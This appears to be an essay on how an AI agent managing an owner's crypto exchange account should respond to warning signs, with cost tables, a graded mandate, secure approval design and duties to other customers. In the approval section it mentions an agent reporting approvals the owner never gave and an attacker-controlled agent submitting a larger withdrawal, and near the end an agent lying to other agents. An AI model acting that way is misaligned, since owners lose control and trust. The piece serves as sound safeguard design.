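Some models stopped too late. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled before checking that the next flight had a suitable seat. An agent could make the same mistake on an exchange by selling, at a loss, a position bought with borrowed money to free up funds, then discovering that withdrawals had closed.

Neither experiment involved a troubled exchange, and stronger models have come out since. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that knowing when to stop was largely independent of general skill at tasks, so a more capable model may not be much better at it. More encouragingly, Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. For now, the owner should write down when the agent must ask rather than leave it to the model's judgment.

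### Leave, check or ask

Some people would have the agent withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Leaving often costs only a fee, and the decisive evidence at Celsius and FTX came out after withdrawals had stopped. A fixed rule also doesn't depend on a model's unreliable judgment, and the agent would follow it even if the chief executive posted reassurances. In the opening example, the agent would correctly move the $40,000 at two o'clock, at a cost of $200.

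The same rule would also close the borrowed position at a loss, even though the risk is well below the 25 percent threshold for exiting that position. In March 2023 it would have sold the owner's USDC at 87 cents. Anyone who could forge a notice could also trigger the rule.

Checking first avoids some of these mistakes. By a quarter past two, the agent could have looked for the notice on the exchange's own site and for margin suspensions at rival exchanges, inspected the payout wallet and sent a $50 test withdrawal. On $40,000, this short delay costs about $30 on average. The checks might reveal a forged notice, or a supplier outage that has also disrupted other exchanges, as probably happened at Uphold.

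But even if the test withdrawal arrives and the rivals are trading normally, the agent still can't see what the exchange owes. It could keep checking until morning, which would be as risky as waiting for the owner, so it needs a deadline set in advance.

One argument for always asking is that the money belongs to the owner, who will probably bear the loss if the agent is wrong. Some errors are also much worse than a failed exchange. Customers of failed exchanges usually get something back, but coins sent to a wrong address are gone. Early products were designed with this caution. Quick and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before a purchase and was trained to refuse bank transfers. If the owner answers within five minutes at midday, the delay costs about $10, so the agent has little reason not to ask.

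The same policy is expensive at two in the morning. The table gives the average cost of each policy for the $40,000, including fees. It assumes that withdrawals are still open then and that, if the exchange is failing, they have a 5 percent chance of closing each hour.

| Policy | 10% risk of failure | 1% risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw at once | $200 | $200 |
| Check for 15 minutes, then withdraw unless the alarm proves false | $140 | $104 |
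| Ask, and withdraw at seven when the owner agrees | $726 | $253 |
| Ask an owner who always knows the truth | $546 | $55 |
| Stay | $2,400 | $240 |

At a 10 percent risk, leaving the platform at once is better than waiting for the owner to wake at seven, even if the owner would know everything. At 1 percent, the difference between the policies is much smaller, and the agent can reasonably let the owner sleep.

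Checking does well in the table partly because of the assumptions that it exposes half of the false alarms and never clears a failing exchange. If it wrongly cleared one failing exchange in ten, its average cost at a 10 percent risk would rise to about $375. It costs less on average than leaving at once only if it wrongly clears fewer than about one failing exchange in forty. Language models have done badly at spotting misleading company statements, so an agent should cancel a cheap withdrawal only when it confirms a specific, innocent cause of the warning signs, not because things generally look fine.

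### A graded mandate

The owner can combine these answers by giving the agent more freedom to take cheap, harmless steps than costly ones. A mandate for the $50,000 account might look like this.

| Situation | Allowed without asking | Needs approval | If the owner is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign of trouble | Pause deposits; cancel orders that would open new positions; withdraw $50 as a test | Anything larger | Keep watching and report in the morning |
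| Two confirmed signs, and the test arrives | Withdraw up to $20,000 of idle money to an approved destination | The other $20,000 of idle money | Withdraw it after one hour |
| Two confirmed signs, with a borrowed position | Nothing | Closing the position | Leave it open |
| Any | None of the steps in the next column | A new destination; new terms of use; a sale more than 2 percent below the price elsewhere | Do nothing |

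The triggers are events the owner can verify afterwards. A trigger such as "a risk above 5 percent" would be hard to enforce, because the probabilities language models give tend to cluster around a few round numbers. The two signs should come from independent sources.

The agent should leave in place any order that limits the owner's losses, such as an instruction to sell if bitcoin falls below a set price. Cancelling every open order would remove that protection when prices may move sharply.

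What the agent does when the owner doesn't reply varies by row because some mistakes cost more than others. Moving idle money needlessly costs the owner a fee, while closing the borrowed position needlessly costs about $1,500. An owner with a very large or risky position might choose differently, and should decide before an emergency.

On the night in the example, the agent would move the first $20,000 at a quarter past two and the rest an hour later. At a 10 percent risk, those delays cost about $88 on average, compared with about $530 for waiting until seven. The owner also gets an hour to stop the second withdrawal.

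The owner should approve a withdrawal destination and send a small amount there while nothing is wrong, because some exchanges refuse to pay a newly added address for a day or more. It is better to approve both a bank account and a wallet, since the wallet can still receive coins if the exchange has stopped dollar payouts. If the agent can send money only to approved destinations, the owner can set a fairly high limit on what it may move without asking. Otherwise, the limit should be no more than the owner could bear to lose.

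The limit should apply to the whole incident rather than to each day. Otherwise, someone could empty the trading account in three nights by forging a new alarm each night. The agent should also need approval to return the money to the exchange, because after just paying to withdraw it, the agent may take a few hours without warning signs as proof that the exchange is safe.

Most current products bar agents from withdrawing, so for their customers the agent's mandate is limited to making preparations and raising a loud alarm. A phone call that overrides the owner's night setting is then worth paying for. Waking the owner at 2:15 a.m. instead of 7:00 saves about $500 on average at a 10 percent risk, but only about $50 at 1 percent, and many owners would rather not be woken for that. An owner who travels a lot could also name a second person who can approve a withdrawal to the same destinations.

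### A message worth waking up for

A half-asleep owner needs to know what has happened, what the agent has already done, what remains to decide and how long there is to decide it. The message should separate what the agent observed from what it inferred. For example:

> Your exchange suspended margin trading at 2:00, and the $3,000 bank payout you were due at 20:00 has not arrived. I found no outage elsewhere that explains this. The exchange may be failing, but most exchanges that show these signs probably recover. A $50 test withdrawal reached your own wallet at 2:09. I requested $20,000 to the same wallet at 2:15, but it has not arrived yet. I will request the other $20,000 at 3:15 unless you stop me. Moving everything costs about $200. Your bitcoin position is still open, and closing it now would cost about $1,500. You can stop or approve a withdrawal by opening the exchange's app yourself.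 This message contains no links.

In the message, the agent describes the withdrawal as requested, not completed, and it should confirm separately that the money has arrived. It also avoids false precision, since "a 9.7 percent risk of insolvency" would suggest a measurement that nobody has made.

The owner's patience is limited, so the agent should send this kind of message rarely and put minor problems in a morning summary. Trinh and colleagues score models on the share of necessary questions they ask and the share of their questions that were necessary, and combine the two so that a model can't do well by asking about everything. An owner could score a few months of alerts in the same way and tighten or loosen the triggers.

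### Approval the agent cannot fake

The owner's approval offers little protection if it passes through the agent. A confused agent might misread "hold on" as consent, or report an approval that the owner never gave. An attacker who controls the agent could show the owner a request for $200 and submit one for $20,000.

The request should therefore reach the owner through something the agent can't write to, such as the exchange's own app or a separate device that holds a signing key. The app or device should show the amount and destination from the transaction itself, not from the agent's description of it. An approval should cover only that transaction and expire within minutes. Software outside the agent should also enforce the withdrawal limit.

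An ordinary email inbox is often a bad place to send approval codes, because many people let the same assistant read their email, and an agent that can read a code can approve its own request. The owner should check whether the agent can read the inbox before relying on any product that sends codes by email.

Stopping the agent should be easier than authorising it. A single tap, from any device the owner has registered, should cancel pending withdrawals and freeze the agent's permissions. If a thief does this, the worst result is that the money stays on the platform, which will usually not matter but will sometimes be expensive.

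### The owner and the other customers

An agent that withdraws its owner's money early may leave less for other customers. The harm depends on the exchange's condition. If the exchange holds every customer's coins, a withdrawal hurts nobody. If it has 80 cents for each dollar it owes, an owner who withdraws $50,000 in full takes $10,000 more than a proportional share, and the other customers lose that amount between them.

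If the exchange is solvent but short of cash, a withdrawal can also destroy value. For example, if the exchange raises $50,000 by selling loans at a 10 percent discount, it loses about $5,600. Enough withdrawals can make the exchange collapse, as happened to most of the simulated banks in FRAIL.

The Restatement clearly requires human agents to be loyal to the principal in everything connected with the relationship. A lawyer or accountant who left a client's money in a shaky bank to protect other depositors would be in serious trouble. Kolt argues that AI agents should also be loyal to society's wider interests, because their widespread use could harm people who never chose to use them.

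That is a good argument for limiting what agents do in large numbers, but a weak one for telling a single agent to stay. If one agent with $50,000 stays while others leave, the exchange gets almost no help and the owner takes the loss. An owner who hired an agent to protect savings would reasonably feel deceived if it put other customers first without saying so. Owners who want to stay in solidarity can put that in the mandate.

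A company that runs agents for thousands of owners has more influence and a harder problem. It might spread their withdrawals over an hour instead of sending them all in the same second. In the $50,000 example, at a 10 percent risk, this delay would cost the average owner about $74. But an hour would do little for an exchange that needs two weeks to sell its loans, and a two-week delay would remove nearly all the benefit of leaving. The real remedies have to come from those who can act for all customers at once. The exchange can suspend withdrawals, and a regulator or court can divide the remaining assets.

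The company still has to choose whose request goes first. By analogy with the Restatement's rules for people who serve several principals, it should treat each owner fairly and tell them in advance how it will choose the order. A random order would be easy to defend, unlike ordering requests by account size or moving the company's own money first because of what it had learned from customers' accounts.

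### Should the agent warn the public?

AscendEX kept accepting deposits for days after it stopped paying withdrawals in June 2026. If a customer's agent had posted "my withdrawal is nine hours late", it might have kept someone else from depositing their savings. Someone has to report a problem first, and the investigator who exposed AscendEX relied on facts that individual customers could observe.

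An agent should not publish a warning that an exchange may fail without asking its owner. If it posted one whenever it accurately estimated the risk at 10 percent, nine in ten warnings would be about exchanges that survived. Other agents might treat the warnings as further evidence of distress and withdraw, causing a few of those exchanges to fail. The owner could be sued for damages, or suspected of market manipulation if the account had bet against the exchange's token.

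A public post about a late payout also compromises the owner's privacy, because it reveals that the owner has money at a particular exchange. That would make the owner an easier target for forged recovery messages. The Restatement bars a human agent from passing on a principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes.

The agent can give the owner a draft report of the problem instead of publishing one itself. The draft should contain only what the agent saw, with times, and leave out words like "insolvent". "I requested 0.2 bitcoin at 20:00 on Tuesday and it had not arrived by 08:00 on Wednesday" is useful to other customers and easy for the exchange to answer. The owner can decide whether to publish the draft, and can also send it to a regulator, who can demand records that customers can't see.

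If the agent's supplier has 5,000 customers at one exchange and 400 of them have late payouts, it has much better evidence of distress than any one customer does. It would need the customers' consent to pool this information, and it should warn all of them at the same time. It should also report the pattern to the exchange and the regulator, who may know of an innocent cause.

An agent that says nothing in public must still be honest when asked. If another customer's agent asks whether withdrawals are working, the first agent can decline to answer, but it should not claim that all is well to keep the queue short while it withdraws its owner's money.
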